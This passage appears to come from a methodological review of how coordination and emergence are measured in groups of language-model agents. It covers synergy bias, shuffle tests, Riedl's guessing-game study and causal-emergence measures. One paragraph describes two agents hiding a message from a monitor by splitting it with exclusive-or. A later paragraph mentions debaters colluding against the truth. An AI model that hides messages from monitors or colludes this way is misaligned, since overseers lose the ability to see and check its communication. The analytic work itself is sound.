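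A tester may not need the decomposition. Riedl and Rosas do not want to replace simpler measures with it, and say its main value is as a framework for understanding what those measures detect. Their claim is convincing because the copied bit and the exclusive-or rule both give a pair of agents 1 bit about the outcome, but only the copied bit would survive the loss of an agent.

The case for calculating synergy routinely is weaker. To find out whether two agents' messages jointly affect an outcome, a tester can change one message, then the other, then both, and compare the results. This gives direct evidence of cause and effect and doesn't require a definition of redundancy. Synergy is more useful when the tester has only logs or needs to decide which combinations of agents to test. There would be more reason to calculate it if it improved predictions, but in Riedl's guessing game neither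 synergy nor redundancy predicted success on its own.

### Synergy without good intentions or a group mind

A high synergy score can come from harmful coordination. Two agents could hide a message from a monitor by having one send a random string of bits and the other send the exclusive-or of that string and the message. Each string looks random on its own, but anyone with both can recover the message. The two strings therefore have perfect synergy when measured against the hidden message. Two agents that honestly combine their separate clues to solve a problem could get the same score.

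Synergy also does not imply that a group thinks or has experiences. Riedl rejects that reading and notes that such joint structure also arises in simple systems, including basic models of how behaviour spreads. A staircase light with a switch at each end has a full bit of synergy, because the position of one switch gives no information about whether the light is on, while the two positions together determine it.

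## Ruling out chance: small samples, null tests and a ten-agent experiment

The examples of synergy so far used known probabilities. A tester has only a log and must estimate the probabilities by counting what the agents did. In a short log, independent agents almost always appear to share information, and much of this spurious information counts as synergy.

### How short runs produce false information

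Suppose two people each toss a fair coin twice. A quarter of the time, both coins land heads once and tails once. In those two rounds, you could predict either coin perfectly from the other, so the estimated mutual information is 1 bit. The rest of the time the estimate is zero. The average estimate is therefore 0.25 bits, although the true value is zero. Averaging over more pairs of coins doesn't help, because an estimate of mutual information is never negative, so the errors can't cancel.

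The cause is that a small sample looks more regular than the process behind it. For a variable with K possible states and N observations, the estimated entropy is too low by about (K − 1)/(2N ln 2) bits. Mutual information is H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y). If X has a states and Y has b, the pair has ab states, so the largest error is in the entropy that the formula subtracts. The result is too high by about

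[(ab − 1) − (a − 1) − (b − 1)] / (2N ln 2) = (a − 1)(b − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits.

Two agents with two options each have four possible joint states now and four in the next round. Over about 20 rounds, the formula gives a bias of 9/27.7, or 0.32 bits. The formula is approximate, and an exact calculation for agents that toss fair coins gives 0.41 bits. Reducing the bias to 0.05 bits would take about 130 rounds.

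Much of this bias ends up in the synergy estimate. The bias is 0.32 bits for the pair and 0.11 bits for one agent. Minimum mutual information (MMI) subtracts the one-agent estimate from the pair estimate, which leaves roughly 0.2 bits of false synergy. The practical criterion is biased downward. For ten two-option agents and a two-state group signal, each estimate of mutual information is about 0.04 bits too high. The criterion adds one such estimate and subtracts ten, so agents that toss coins score about −0.32 bits on average.

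Pooling rounds from several groups increases the sample size but can create a false dependence between agents. If some groups settle on high guesses and others on low ones, an agent's current guess helps predict its partner's next guess simply because both agents are in the same group.

### Binning, smoothing and bias correction

An agent that can guess any whole number from 0 to 50 has 51 options. Two such agents have 2,601 joint states and nearly seven million possible transitions between those states, too many for any realistic log to cover. Analysts therefore sort the guesses into a few bins. Riedl used two bins of equal size, so each guess counts only as high or low.

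Adding just a third bin gives two agents nine joint states, and the formula then gives a bias of 64/27.7, or 2.3 bits, over 20 rounds. The formula is no longer reliable here, because 20 observations leave at least 61 of the table's 81 cells empty. For agents that choose bins at random, the exact average bias is 1.6 bits, about half of the 3.2 bits that is the maximum possible information between their current and future joint states.

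Two bins reduce the bias but lose detail. An agent that alternates between 20 and 21 looks the same as one that alternates between 0 and 50. The binning also labels the group's error high or low relative to its usual level, so the labels may not match the "too high" and "too low" feedback that the agents receive.

Jeffreys smoothing, which Riedl used, deals with empty cells by adding half an observation to every cell before calculating probabilities. With two bins, this adds 8 invented observations to 20 real ones. With three, it adds 40.5, about twice the number of real ones. Because the invented observations are spread evenly, they make the agents look less dependent on each other, which removes some real information from the estimate along with the spurious information.

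Another approach is to estimate the bias and remove it. The Miller–Madow correction adds back (K − 1)/(2N ln 2) bits to each entropy estimate. Analysts can also shuffle the data to remove any real effect, recalculate the measure and subtract the result from the original score.

All of these methods correct the average error but not the scatter in individual scores. Over 20 rounds, at least one in 20 pairs of unrelated agents with two options each will appear to carry more than 0.6 bits of information about their joint future. To judge a single score, a tester needs to know the range of scores that chance can produce.

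### What each shuffle removes

A null test finds that range by shuffling the data many times and recalculating the measure each time. The p-value is the chance of getting a score at least as high as the real one when the effect is absent. With B shuffles, a standard estimate is

p = (1 + number of shuffles that score at least as high) / (1 + B),

so 200 shuffles can't give a p-value below about 0.005. By convention, researchers call a result significant if p is below 0.05.

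A low p-value shows only that the real data differ from the shuffled data, so its meaning depends on what the shuffle changed.

| Shuffle | What it keeps | What it breaks | What can look like coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap guesses between agents within each round | The group's total in every round | The link between an agent's past and future guesses | Agents with different fixed habits |
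| Shift each agent's record by a different number of rounds | Each agent's own sequence | Which guesses happened together | Agents that react alike to the same feedback |
| Cut the run into short blocks and reorder them for all agents at once | Guesses made in the same round, and changes within a block | Changes from one block to the next | Agents that repeat or alternate by themselves |

The two independent agents from the previous section, which usually repeat their last choice, have an MMI synergy of 0.53 bits. A shift in time preserves this score, but reordering blocks of two rounds breaks every second transition, which lowers the score to about 0.14 bits in a long run. An analyst who subtracted 0.14 from 0.53 would report 0.39 bits of corrected synergy between agents that never interact.

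In the main text, Riedl describes shifting agents in time, which keeps each agent's own behaviour intact. According to the appendix, however, the corrected scores come from reordering blocks for all agents together. Riedl also removed each agent's linear trend before this test, but an agent can repeat or alternate without any upward or downward trend.

### Agents that hear the same feedback

Shared feedback can also make agents look coordinated. If ten agents all raise their guesses after "too low" and lower them after "too high", their guesses move together even though no agent takes the others into account. Shifting the agents' records in time relative to one another would break this pattern, so the real group would look coordinated by comparison.

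Riedl and Rosas advise researchers to rule out shared cues. Shuffling the log never does this completely, so researchers need a model of what agents would do if they only followed the feedback. Riedl built one from ten simulated agents that each run a binary search, guessing the middle of the range, discarding the half that the feedback rules out, and repeating. All ten make the same guess, so their total is always a multiple of ten. It can hit the target only when the target is divisible by ten, and otherwise it usually swings above and below the target. Riedl subtracted these agents' behaviour from the real data and tested what was left.

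This removes feedback-following only if real agents search the same way as the simulated ones. A more direct control would give live agents feedback recorded from a different group. They would still all hear the same messages, but their guesses would not affect what they heard next. Any score that stayed as high as in real groups could not come from mutual adjustment.

### The guessing game

Riedl's experiment, published in 2026 at the ICLR machine-learning conference, is the fullest test so far of synergy measures on groups of language models. Riedl illustrates why identical agents fail with an example in which ten agents' guesses must add up to 55. If all ten guess 5, their total of 50 is too low, and if they all move to 6, their total of 60 is too high. They can succeed if five guess 5 and five guess 6, but they can't discuss who should guess which number.

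In a preliminary study, Riedl ran 7,150 groups of 3 to 15 GPT-4.1 agents at different temperatures. Each extra agent reduced the odds of success by about 8 per cent. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 increased the odds by about 50 per cent, which is consistent with the idea that some randomness helps identical agents behave differently from one another.

The main experiment used groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents at a temperature of 1, with 200 groups in each of three conditions:

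- In the plain condition, the prompt explained the game and told agents to use binary search.
- In the persona condition, each agent also received one of 20 invented characters, such as a Serbian quantum engineer who likes classical music.
- In the theory-of-mind condition, agents had personas and instructions to consider what others might guess and to "adapt your own adjustment to complement the group".

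All three prompts asked the agents to help the group reach the number. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) points out that the study therefore measured coordination among agents that knew they were in a group and had a common goal. Riedl's experiment can't show whether agents would coordinate without being asked. The theory-of-mind prompt even described the complementary roles that Riedl then looked for. Riedl didn't test this prompt's instruction without personas, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the instruction alone from the effect of combining it with a persona.

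Success rates did not differ significantly between the three conditions. But with 200 groups in each, the test could easily have missed a real difference of less than about ten percentage points.

### A combined result that is hard to explain

Riedl applied the practical criterion to each group, using the group's error as the signal. About 3.5 per cent of groups (21 of 600) had a p-value below 0.05, when chance alone would produce about 30. Yet combining the groups' p-values gave a result below 10⁻¹⁶, both overall and in every condition.

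The combination used Fisher's method, which adds up the logarithms of k independent p-values,

X² = −2 Σ ln pᵢ,

and compares the total with a chi-squared distribution with 2k degrees of freedom. The method can find an effect that is too weak to show in any one group. Five groups with p = 0.15 each, for example, have a combined p-value of 0.04.

The 21 significant groups can't account for the result. Even if each had the lowest p-value possible with 200 shuffles, and the p-values of the other 579 groups were spread evenly between 0.05 and 1, the combined p-value would be about 0.5. The evidence must come mainly from the groups that were not significant. If their p-values were spread between 0.05 and 0.5, the combined value would indeed fall below 10⁻¹⁶.

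A small amount of synergy in most groups could produce this pattern. So could a shuffle that breaks something other than coordination, because a slight error repeated across 600 groups makes the combined p-value extremely small. The calculation of p might also produce it. If p is the share of shuffles that score at least as high as the real data, it can be exactly zero, and a single zero makes the combined p-value zero regardless of the other groups. In the appendix, Riedl does not report the distribution of the p-values or explain the discrepancy.

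Riedl's results for a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, are another reason for caution. The share of significant groups was almost the same, at 3.3 per cent, but the combined p-value was 1.000. If a test works properly and there is no effect, a combined p-value that close to 1 should be as rare as one equally close to 0. The result suggests that the real groups scored consistently lower than the shuffled ones. This could happen if the agents swung back and forth in step, since the practical criterion penalises redundancy.

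Even at face value, a combined p-value below 10⁻¹⁶ means only that some groups differ from their shuffled versions, not that a typical group has synergy or that the effect is large. Riedl therefore also subtracted the median shuffled score from each group's real score and used a Wilcoxon signed-rank test to check whether the corrected scores tended to lie above zero. They did in all three conditions. The median was 0.07 bits after removing time trends and 0.11 bits after subtracting the simulated binary searchers.

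The practical criterion's main advantage is that a positive score guarantees synergy, but the correction removes that guarantee. A group with a real score of −0.2 and a shuffled score of −0.32 gets a corrected score of +0.12. With two bins, the group signal can give at most 1 bit about its own future, so no uncorrected score can exceed 1 bit. The highest published corrected score was 4.88 bits. The shuffled score for that group must have been −3.88 bits or lower, so most of its apparent synergy came from the correction.

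### The condition called most collective

Riedl concludes that the theory-of-mind prompt turned collections of agents into integrated groups. He writes on a web page about the paper that both main measures were significantly elevated in that condition, but the numbers in the paper are mostly evidence against this.

| Test on GPT-4.1 groups | Plain | Persona | Theory of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical criterion, trend removed (p) | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.02 |
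| Groups with significant pairwise synergy | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Pairwise synergy, three bins, trend removed (p) | 0.0004 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.991 |
| Pairwise synergy, three bins, simulated searchers subtracted (p) | 0.999 | 0.896 | 0.025 |

The pairwise results are stronger than those for the practical criterion, since 32 per cent of all groups were individually significant. The share fell to 20 per cent with MMI and the Miller–Madow correction. But the theory-of-mind condition had the smallest share in both analyses, and with two bins its corrected scores were not significantly above zero (p = 0.099).

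The last row of the table is the best evidence for Riedl's interpretation. Only the theory-of-mind groups pass the test that subtracts the simulated searchers, which Riedl argues is stricter because it removes what agents would do by following the feedback alone. The argument is reasonable, but accepting it means giving up the pairwise evidence for synergy in the other two conditions. Under the simpler test, the theory-of-mind groups had the least synergy. Neither test supports both of Riedl's claims, that synergy was present in all three conditions and that the theory-of-mind prompt made it most effective. The three-bin estimates are also the most exposed to empty cells.

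Other checks leave the ranking just as uncertain. Using only the first 15 rounds, the combined test of the practical criterion was significant for the plain and theory-of-mind groups and marginal for the persona groups. Using only the first ten, it was significant only for the theory-of-mind groups (p = 0.028). With so many combinations of measure, condition and correction, one or two p-values near 0.03 are weak evidence.

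The clearest difference between conditions was in I₃, Riedl's measure of how much information three agents' current guesses together give about the group's next error. It was higher with the theory-of-mind prompt than in either of the other conditions (p < 0.001 for both), but it doesn't isolate synergy because it also counts redundant information. Ten identical agents that switch together every round would have the highest possible I₃ for a two-state signal, and no synergy. Only about 2 per cent of the GPT-4.1 groups had a significant I₃, compared with 15.8 per cent of the Llama 3.1 8B groups. About nine-tenths of the Llama groups failed the task, and Riedl attributes their higher I₃ figure to oscillation.

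To isolate what the third agent adds, Riedl subtracted the information from the best pair:

G₃ = I₃ − (the most that any two of the three agents give).

G₃ was significantly positive in 20 per cent of groups, but it was lower in the theory-of-mind condition than in the plain one (p = 0.036). Estimation bias makes raw values of G₃ hard to interpret, because with 20 rounds and two bins even unrelated agents would score roughly 0.1 bits. In their later summary of the experiment, Riedl and Rosas locate the synergy in "agent pairs, not triplets". The evidence that these groups of ten had any structure beyond pairs is therefore weak.

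The claim that prompts made agents differ from one another has better support. Riedl compared a statistical model in which all agents follow the same pattern with models in which each has its own typical guess, or its own trend over time. This comparison does not require sorting the data into bins. Agents differed significantly in more groups in the persona condition than in the plain one, and in still more with the theory-of-mind prompt. The particular personas a group received had no detectable effect on its success or synergy. However, ten agents with different fixed habits would also pass the model comparison, so passing it does not show that agents coordinated.

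### Did synergy help groups succeed?

Synergy is hard to link to success in this game because a run ends when the group hits the target. Groups that fail play longer and have more time to develop complicated patterns, so synergy can appear to cause failure. Successful groups leave short records, which have the largest estimation bias.

Riedl dealt with this by measuring synergy and redundancy over the first ten rounds only. About 23 per cent of groups finished too early to measure, so Riedl gave more weight to remaining groups with similarly easy targets. Because the weights depended only on target difficulty, they would not make up for the absence of any groups that finished early through unusually good coordination.

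In a regression that controlled for the target's difficulty and the prompt condition, neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success on its own, but their interaction did (β = 0.24, p = 0.014). Each was more favourably associated with success when the other was high, and in terms of odds, each increased the benefit of the other by 27 per cent. Riedl takes this to mean that a group needs both a shared aim and different contributions, as human teams do.

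That is plausible, but one interaction without a main effect is a fragile result, especially when the analyst also had to choose a cut-off, a redundancy measure and a weighting method. Riedl found the same result with a second estimation method, so the estimator alone is less likely to be responsible. But the regression only describes the groups used to fit it, so it doesn't show that knowing a new group's synergy would improve a prediction based on its target's difficulty.

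Riedl also used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the prompt's effect on success passes through synergy. The estimate was 3.4 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from about 0 to 7 and p = 0.053. Riedl calls this marginal in the main text but significant in the appendix. The analysis also assumes that, after controls, nothing else affects both synergy and success. Randomly assigning prompts doesn't guarantee this, because Riedl did not assign the levels of synergy.

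Riedl acknowledges most of these difficulties, writing that synergy is hard to establish from so little data, that the pairwise measure misses anything involving more than two agents, and that one task is not enough. Riedl also says future work should connect synergy to performance more directly.

### Other models

Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models, running 100 groups per condition. The p-values below are for corrected pairwise synergy, and both columns list the conditions in the order plain, persona, theory of mind.

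| Model | Success rate | p for pairwise synergy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11%, 14%, 6% | 0.252, 0.020, 0.061 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53%, 59%, 61% | 0.110, 0.012, 0.200 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60%, 75%, 71% | 0.006, 0.193, 0.003 |
| Qwen3 235B | 51%, 71%, 58% | all below 10⁻⁹ |

The combined test found pairwise synergy in all four models, including the one that nearly always failed. On the practical criterion, the test was significant only for Llama 70B and Qwen3. In three of the four models, groups did best with personas alone. Gemini's groups showed significant pairwise synergy in every condition except their most successful one, where it should have been easiest to find if synergy were a good guide to performance.

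Qwen3 needed a different prompt because its agents often got stuck reasoning about feedback that seemed contradictory, such as 8 being too low and 9 too high. They either failed to conclude that the other agents' guesses had changed, or considered this possibility but could not decide what to do. Riedl added a line telling agents to repeat their last guess if they kept re-evaluating it. This solved the problem, but the rule can also stabilise a group without any synergy, which makes Qwen3's results harder to compare with those of the other models.

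### Later experiments with the same game

Two other teams have used versions of the game, but neither repeated the synergy tests. Ilami and Heydari (2026), in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, had ten copies of Qwen 2.5 7B play for 20 rounds and let some agents see others' past guesses. They chose at random who could see whom, varying the number of links from none to all 90. Groups with more links tended to get closer to the target. For a fixed number of links, the arrangement made no significant difference (p = 0.79).

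They also tested whether an agent's changes followed the earlier actions of the agents it could see, beyond what the whole group's trend would predict. The changes did follow those actions, both in the guessing game and in all five other games they tried. This test handles shared feedback better than a shuffle does, because every agent receives the feedback but only some see a particular agent's guesses. However, they used one small model and 12 runs per setting, so the results are weak evidence of how large the effect would be elsewhere.

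*High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) matched groups of 2 to 17 AI agents to earlier human groups that had played with the same targets. In games where players learned how far off the total was, human groups corrected about 77 per cent of the error on average, while the models' groups corrected about 139 per cent and so overshot. In large groups, 19 per cent of human players kept the same guess for a whole game, but no AI agent ever did. Players who keep the same guess leave the others with fewer changing guesses to adjust to.

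Maini and colleagues also told agents to develop a consistent role that differed from the others' roles, much as Riedl's theory-of-mind prompt did. This gave no consistent benefit, though they tested it only in groups of two or three, whose agents also learned the group's previous total. With exact feedback, DeepSeek-V3 groups averaged 10.6 rounds instead of 8.5, and Gemini groups averaged 10.8 instead of 7.2, while Llama 3.3 groups improved from 11.3 to 10.0. Mixing different models made agents' behaviour more varied but did not improve performance either.

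Changing how often agents switched guesses did help. Maini and colleagues trained a Qwen model by rewarding it for keeping its previous guess and giving a sensible reason. The model changed its guess almost every round before training and almost never by the end. In tests of 15 games per version, versions from the middle of training often solved more games than those at either extreme. A tester can calculate the switching rate by counting changed guesses, without estimating entropies.

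## Testing whether a group is better described as one whole

A tester can also study a group by comparing two models of it, one that tracks every agent and a simpler one that tracks only the group as a whole. If the simpler model predicts what happens next just as well, the tester can ignore the differences between agents for that purpose and treat the group as a unit. Unlike synergy measures, this comparison doesn't need a definition of redundancy, but the tester still has to choose the parts and the group signal.

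### Effective information

Erik Hoel and co-authors introduced a theory of "causal emergence" in 2013. They argued that causes and effects can be more tightly linked in a coarse description of a system than in a detailed one. Their measure, effective information, is the mutual information between a system's current state and its next state when an experimenter sets the current state at random, with every state equally likely.

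In Hoel's four-state example, a system in any of the first three states moves at random among those three, and a system in the fourth stays there. The states could describe a support ticket handled by a group of three agents. Each round, an open ticket goes to one of the agents at random, regardless of who had it before, and a closed ticket stays closed.

If the experimenter starts the system equally often in each state, all four states are also equally likely to come next, so the next state has an entropy of 2 bits. Knowing the starting state leaves log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits of uncertainty if the ticket is open and none if it is closed. The average uncertainty is 0.75 × 1.585 = 1.19 bits, so effective information is 2 − 1.19 = 0.81 bits.

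If the three open states are merged into one, the ticket is either open or closed and always stays that way. With these two starting states equally likely, effective information is 1 bit. The merged description scores 0.19 bits more than the original because it leaves out who holds the ticket, which has no effect on whether the ticket stays open.

### Objections to the uniform distribution

The 0.19 bits arise because the ticket starts open 75 per cent of the time in the four-state calculation but 50 per cent of the time in the two-state one. If it starts open 75 per cent of the time in both, both descriptions give 0.81 bits. Merging states can never increase mutual information when both descriptions use the same distribution. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson raised this as a criticism of the theory.

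Barnett and Seth (2021), in *Dynamical independence*, add that a uniform distribution doesn't exist for many systems with continuous states. They argue that even where one does exist, it may not reflect causation as it actually happens. A group of agents may never visit most of the states that the calculation treats as equally likely.

The result also depends on how the analyst divides up the states. Suppose closed tickets also come in three kinds that change at random among themselves. Effective information is then log₂ 6 − log₂ 3 = 1 bit before merging and 1 bit after, so merging brings no gain, although it makes just as much sense as before. Searching for the best grouping is also a problem, because eight states can be grouped in 4,140 ways, and some groupings will score well by luck when the probabilities are estimated from a short log.

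Hoel replies in *Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025) that the strength of a cause shouldn't depend on how often it occurs. He argues that if the coarse description had to inherit its distribution from the detailed one, measuring how strongly a light switch controls a bulb would involve counting their atoms. Comolatti and Hoel also argue, in *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022), that the effect doesn't depend on one measure. They compared many measures of causation under three ways of choosing the distribution, and found causal emergence in every case except overall effective information under the observed distribution, which is the case Aaronson had raised.

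### Hoel's revised theory

Hoel's 2025 revision replaces effective information with a score that has two parts. Determinism measures how certain the next state is once the current one is known, and degeneracy measures how far different states lead to the same next states. For n states,

determinism = 1 − H(next | current) / log₂ n,

degeneracy = 1 − H(next) / log₂ n.

Determinism minus degeneracy equals effective information divided by log₂ n. For the original ticket, this score rises from 0.41 to 1 when the open states merge. For the six-state ticket, where effective information showed no gain, it rises from 0.39 to 1. Hoel also now merges states step by step, rather than picking a single best grouping, and credits each step with the gain it adds. This shows whether the structure lies at one scale or is spread over several.

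The new score still increases if the ticket starts open 75 per cent of the time in both descriptions, so the increase doesn't depend on the uniform distribution. But both descriptions then contain the same 0.81 bits, and the score rises from 0.41 to 0.81 only because it divides those bits by log₂ n, which falls from 2 to 1. In this form, the revision meets the objection by rewarding descriptions with fewer states.

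Hoel would reply that merging states is more than compression, because it doesn't always raise the score. If a system has eight states and always stays in the one it is in, merging them into two doesn't help, because the discarded detail was perfectly predictable. A higher score after merging therefore means that the detailed description contains noise or duplication that the coarse one leaves out. This is useful to know, but it doesn't show that the group can do anything its members can't.

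Hoel acknowledges that the method depends on the chosen sequence of merging steps, and that the number of possible groupings grows very rapidly with the size of the system. *Finding emergence in data by maximizing effective information* (2023) describes a way to learn a grouping from data instead of trying every one. Testers who use this approach should repeat the whole search on shuffled data, because the search will also find high-scoring groupings in noise.

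### Dynamical independence

Barnett and Seth use a different test, which needs no artificial distribution. They call a group signal dynamically independent if the history of the individual parts adds nothing to a prediction based on the signal's own history. In terms of transfer entropy, with X for all the parts and Y for the signal, the condition is

T(X→Y) = 0.

For example, a galaxy's total momentum can be predicted perfectly without knowing where any star is. Almost no arbitrary summary of the stars would have this property.

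The majority rule from the naming-game discussion also passes the test, because the share of agents choosing A depends only on the previous share and chance. If each agent follows the majority of fixed partners instead of random ones, the share usually fails the test, because the next share also depends on which agents chose A and whom they are connected to.

The ticket's open or closed status also passes, but being simpler does not improve its result. Hoel measures whether cause and effect are more tightly linked in the coarse description, while Barnett and Seth test only whether that description is self-contained.

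A signal can pass a test for dynamical independence even if it is unpredictable. If one agent tosses a coin every round and ignores everyone else, the results are dynamically independent of the group because nothing predicts them. Barnett and Seth consider this a strength of their definition, since it is useful to discover that part of a system is noise. *Software in the natural world* (2024), which extends their framework, counts it among the weaknesses such an approach inherits. A tester looking for coordination should also require that the signal's past predict its future.

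Measures of emergence can contradict each other. Granger emergence, an earlier measure of Seth's, increases when the parts help to predict the whole. Barnett and Seth show that for any signal calculated from the parts' current states, Granger emergence reduces to the transfer entropy that they now want to be zero. The signals that score highest on the older measure are therefore the least emergent on the newer one.

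Dynamical independence can be tested from logs alone, but the logs must be long because short ones inflate transfer entropy too. A significance test doesn't solve this problem, because failing to detect an influence in 20 rounds is weak evidence that there is none. Barnett and Seth developed their search method for linear systems. In a simulated network of nine variables, it found one perfectly independent summary made of two numbers and another made of six, but none made of five. Language-model agents are not linear, and Barnett and Seth warn that some non-linear systems are hard to analyse.

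### When a group acts like one agent

A group signal can be self-contained without the group pursuing a goal. Suppose several sellers each pay c per unit, and buyers will purchase a total of 100 − p units at price p. A single seller would maximise profit by charging (100 + c)/2, while rivals who undercut one another would push the price down to c. If the cost rises from 20 to 40, a single seller raises the price from 60 to 70, and competing sellers raise it from 20 to 40. Sellers who go from 60 to 70 are therefore acting like one firm, even if nobody told them to maximise their joint profit.

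*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) defines a collective agent as a group whose joint actions can be successfully predicted by treating them as the rational pursuit of a goal. Its detailed model is a causal game, which describes who decides what, what each decision affects, what each decision-maker wants, and how each one's strategy would change if other parts of the game changed.

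The simpler model has to be a causal abstraction of the detailed one. To check this, the analyst makes a change y in the detailed model and summarises the outcome. The analyst then translates y into a change ω(y) in the simpler model and runs that instead. The two results must match:

P(summary of the detailed outcome, after y) = P(outcome in the simpler model, after ω(y)).

This must hold when nothing changes and for every change that has a translation. It resembles Carroll and Parola's requirement for a good summary, but also covers interventions.

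### The actor and the critic

Jørgensen and colleagues apply the definition to a common design in reinforcement learning, where programs learn from rewards. An actor chooses actions and a critic predicts the reward for each one. The actor tries to get the highest prediction, and the critic tries to predict accurately. So neither directly pursues the reward, but the two together seem to.

Suppose state A gives a reward 90 per cent of the time and state B gives one 10 per cent of the time. Action 1 leads to A with probability 0.75 and action 0 leads to A with probability 0.25; otherwise they lead to B. An accurate critic predicts 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7 for action 1 and 0.3 for action 0, so the actor chooses action 1. If the two states swap rewards, the predictions also swap and the actor chooses action 0. A single agent seeking the reward would make the same choices.

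Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this match holds whatever the rewards and the effects of the actions, provided the critic's predictions are the best possible. This explains a puzzle from earlier work. A standard analysis of each part's incentives suggests that neither the actor nor the critic has a reason to manipulate the state of the world, but the pair does, so checking the parts' goals separately would miss the pair's incentive.

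Two agents can share a goal without acting as a single agent. Suppose each earns 1 point if both choose 0, 2 points if both choose 1, and nothing if their choices differ. A single agent controlling both choices would always pick 1 for both. Two separate agents can get stuck at 0, because neither gains by switching alone. They count as a collective agent if each chooses on the assumption that the other will adapt, but not if each just makes the best response to what the other is doing.

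### Why constant goals have to be excluded

If the definition allowed any goal, anything would count as an agent, because all behaviour is equally rational for a group that values every outcome the same. Such a goal also can't be used to predict what the group will do. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its strategy differs between at least two situations.

This requirement excludes a program that always does the same thing. But as written, it admits a group that responds to its situation arbitrarily, because a goal that values every outcome equally is compatible with any response. A tester should also require that the proposed goal rule out some responses the group could have made.

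The researchers also prove that a group is not a non-trivial agent if none of its members' strategies responds to changes elsewhere and the simpler model keeps all the information on which the group's decision depends. A set of fixed scripts, for instance, can't become a non-trivial agent just because an analyst describes it at a higher level.

### Measuring collective agency in voting

To show how to measure degrees of collective agency, Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country votes on its level of pollution, q. Citizens benefit from their own country's pollution up to a point, but suffer from the world total, Q:

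utility = aq − bq² − dQ²,

where a, b and d vary between citizens. The researchers lowered a by different amounts for different citizens, as a tax or a campaign might, and calculated how much each country would then pollute. They tried to predict these levels with a simpler model in which each country is one agent with a utility of the same form. A neural network learned from 1,000 such changes how to translate citizens' preferences into a country's, and the researchers tested it on 500 others. The baseline was to predict that pollution would not change.

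| Voting rule | Error of the one-agent model | Error of the baseline | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule, payments give citizens a reason to report their preferences honestly, and the country picks the level with the highest total utility. The sum of the citizens' utilities has the same form as a single citizen's utility, so each country is exactly one agent by construction. The 95 per cent result is therefore a test of the method rather than a discovery about voting. The median result is more informative because nothing guaranteed it. Under the random dictator rule, one randomly chosen citizen decides for each country. Part of the error is then unavoidable because no model can predict who will be chosen.

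The baseline is weak, though, because any model that learned how pollution responds to preferences could beat a prediction of no change. Jørgensen and colleagues don't report the error of a neural network that predicts pollution directly, without assuming that countries have goals. Without that comparison, we can't tell from the 88.6 per cent whether treating a country as an agent improved the prediction.

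### Listing the states that only a group reaches

Szabo and Teo (2015), in *Formalization of Weak Emergence in Multiagent Systems*, start from the parts instead of a model of the whole. They list every state that each agent reaches when it runs alone, and overlay these lists in every possible combination. They then run the agents together. The emergent states are those that the group reaches but no combination of solo runs contains:

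emergent states = states of the interacting group − combined solo states.

This is close to the plain meaning of emergent behaviour, which is something a group's members don't do alone. It would include the Amazon price spiral, which the synergy test excludes.

Szabo and Teo tested the method on simulated ducks and geese that avoid collisions and stay close to their own kind. Ten birds on a grid of 64 cells passed through an average of 26 states together, and 23 of these were emergent. To find them, the researchers had to generate 13,314,066 combined solo states, compared with 767 for four birds. An emergent state is only a candidate for interesting behaviour, and someone still has to define flocking, for example as at least five birds of one type flying together.

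To handle larger groups, Szabo and Teo skip the solo combinations and label a state emergent if interaction has changed the agents by more than a chosen threshold. This let them study 1,024 birds in about nine hours, but they labelled 4,060 of 4,072 states emergent, which hardly narrows the search. The shortcut also leaves out indirect interaction, so it would be a poor fit for Riedl's guessing game, where agents affect one another only through shared feedback.

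### What each measure requires

| Measure | What the tester has to obtain |
|---|---|
| Effective information | The probability of every next state from every starting state, including states the group rarely visits |
| Dynamical independence | Long logs of the group signal and of every agent, but no interventions |
| Collective agency | The group's behaviour after many changes to its members' goals or surroundings, and a proposed goal for the whole |
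| Szabo and Teo's emergent states | Every state the agents reach together, and every combination of states they reach alone |

Ten agents with two options each have 1,024 joint states, so the table of transition probabilities between states has more than a million entries. Estimating these probabilities by starting the group 20 times in each state would take 20,480 runs. Real agents also have memories, so two groups that have just made the same choices can still be in different states.

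Listing states is even less practical when agents write text. A language model that samples its words at random seldom produces the same long message twice. Almost every group conversation would count as emergent under Szabo and Teo's definition unless the tester first sorted messages into a few categories, and the result would then depend on the categories chosen.

The Cooperative AI Foundation, where Hammond works, acknowledges that the definitions proposed by Szabo and Teo and by Jørgensen and colleagues either need infeasibly many observations and interventions or rely on abstractions that are hard to apply. It is seeking to fund more practical versions.

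### Use on groups of language models

None of these four measures appears to have been tested on a group of language models. Riedl's experiment used synergy measures instead. *The Causally Emergent Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) reports that causal emergence tended to move in the direction of rising reward as reinforcement-learning agents trained in six environments. But the study examined agents one at a time, and its measure, like Riedl's, came from information decomposition rather than effective information.

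Jørgensen and colleagues suggest applying their definition to debate, a safety method in which AI systems argue against each other to expose each other's errors. Debate could fail if the debaters colluded and in effect became one agent with a goal other than the truth. A tester could change one debater's reward for winning and check whether both debaters adjust as a single agent would. The researchers report no experiment on this.

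A tester can already run a basic version of the comparison with ordinary forecasting tools. One model predicts the group signal from the signal's own past, and another also uses what each agent did. The tester fits both models to some runs and compares their errors on other runs. The simpler model may have lower error only because it has fewer parameters to estimate from limited data. In the ticket example, the four-state model has 12 free probabilities and the two-state model has two.

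A tester can intervene to check whether the detail omitted from the group signal matters. The tester picks two situations with the same signal, such as two in which six of ten agents support option A but a different six in each, and starts live groups from both. If outcomes differ more often between the two starting situations than between repeated runs from the same one, the signal leaves out something that affects the outcome.

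## Reading internal activations across a group of agents

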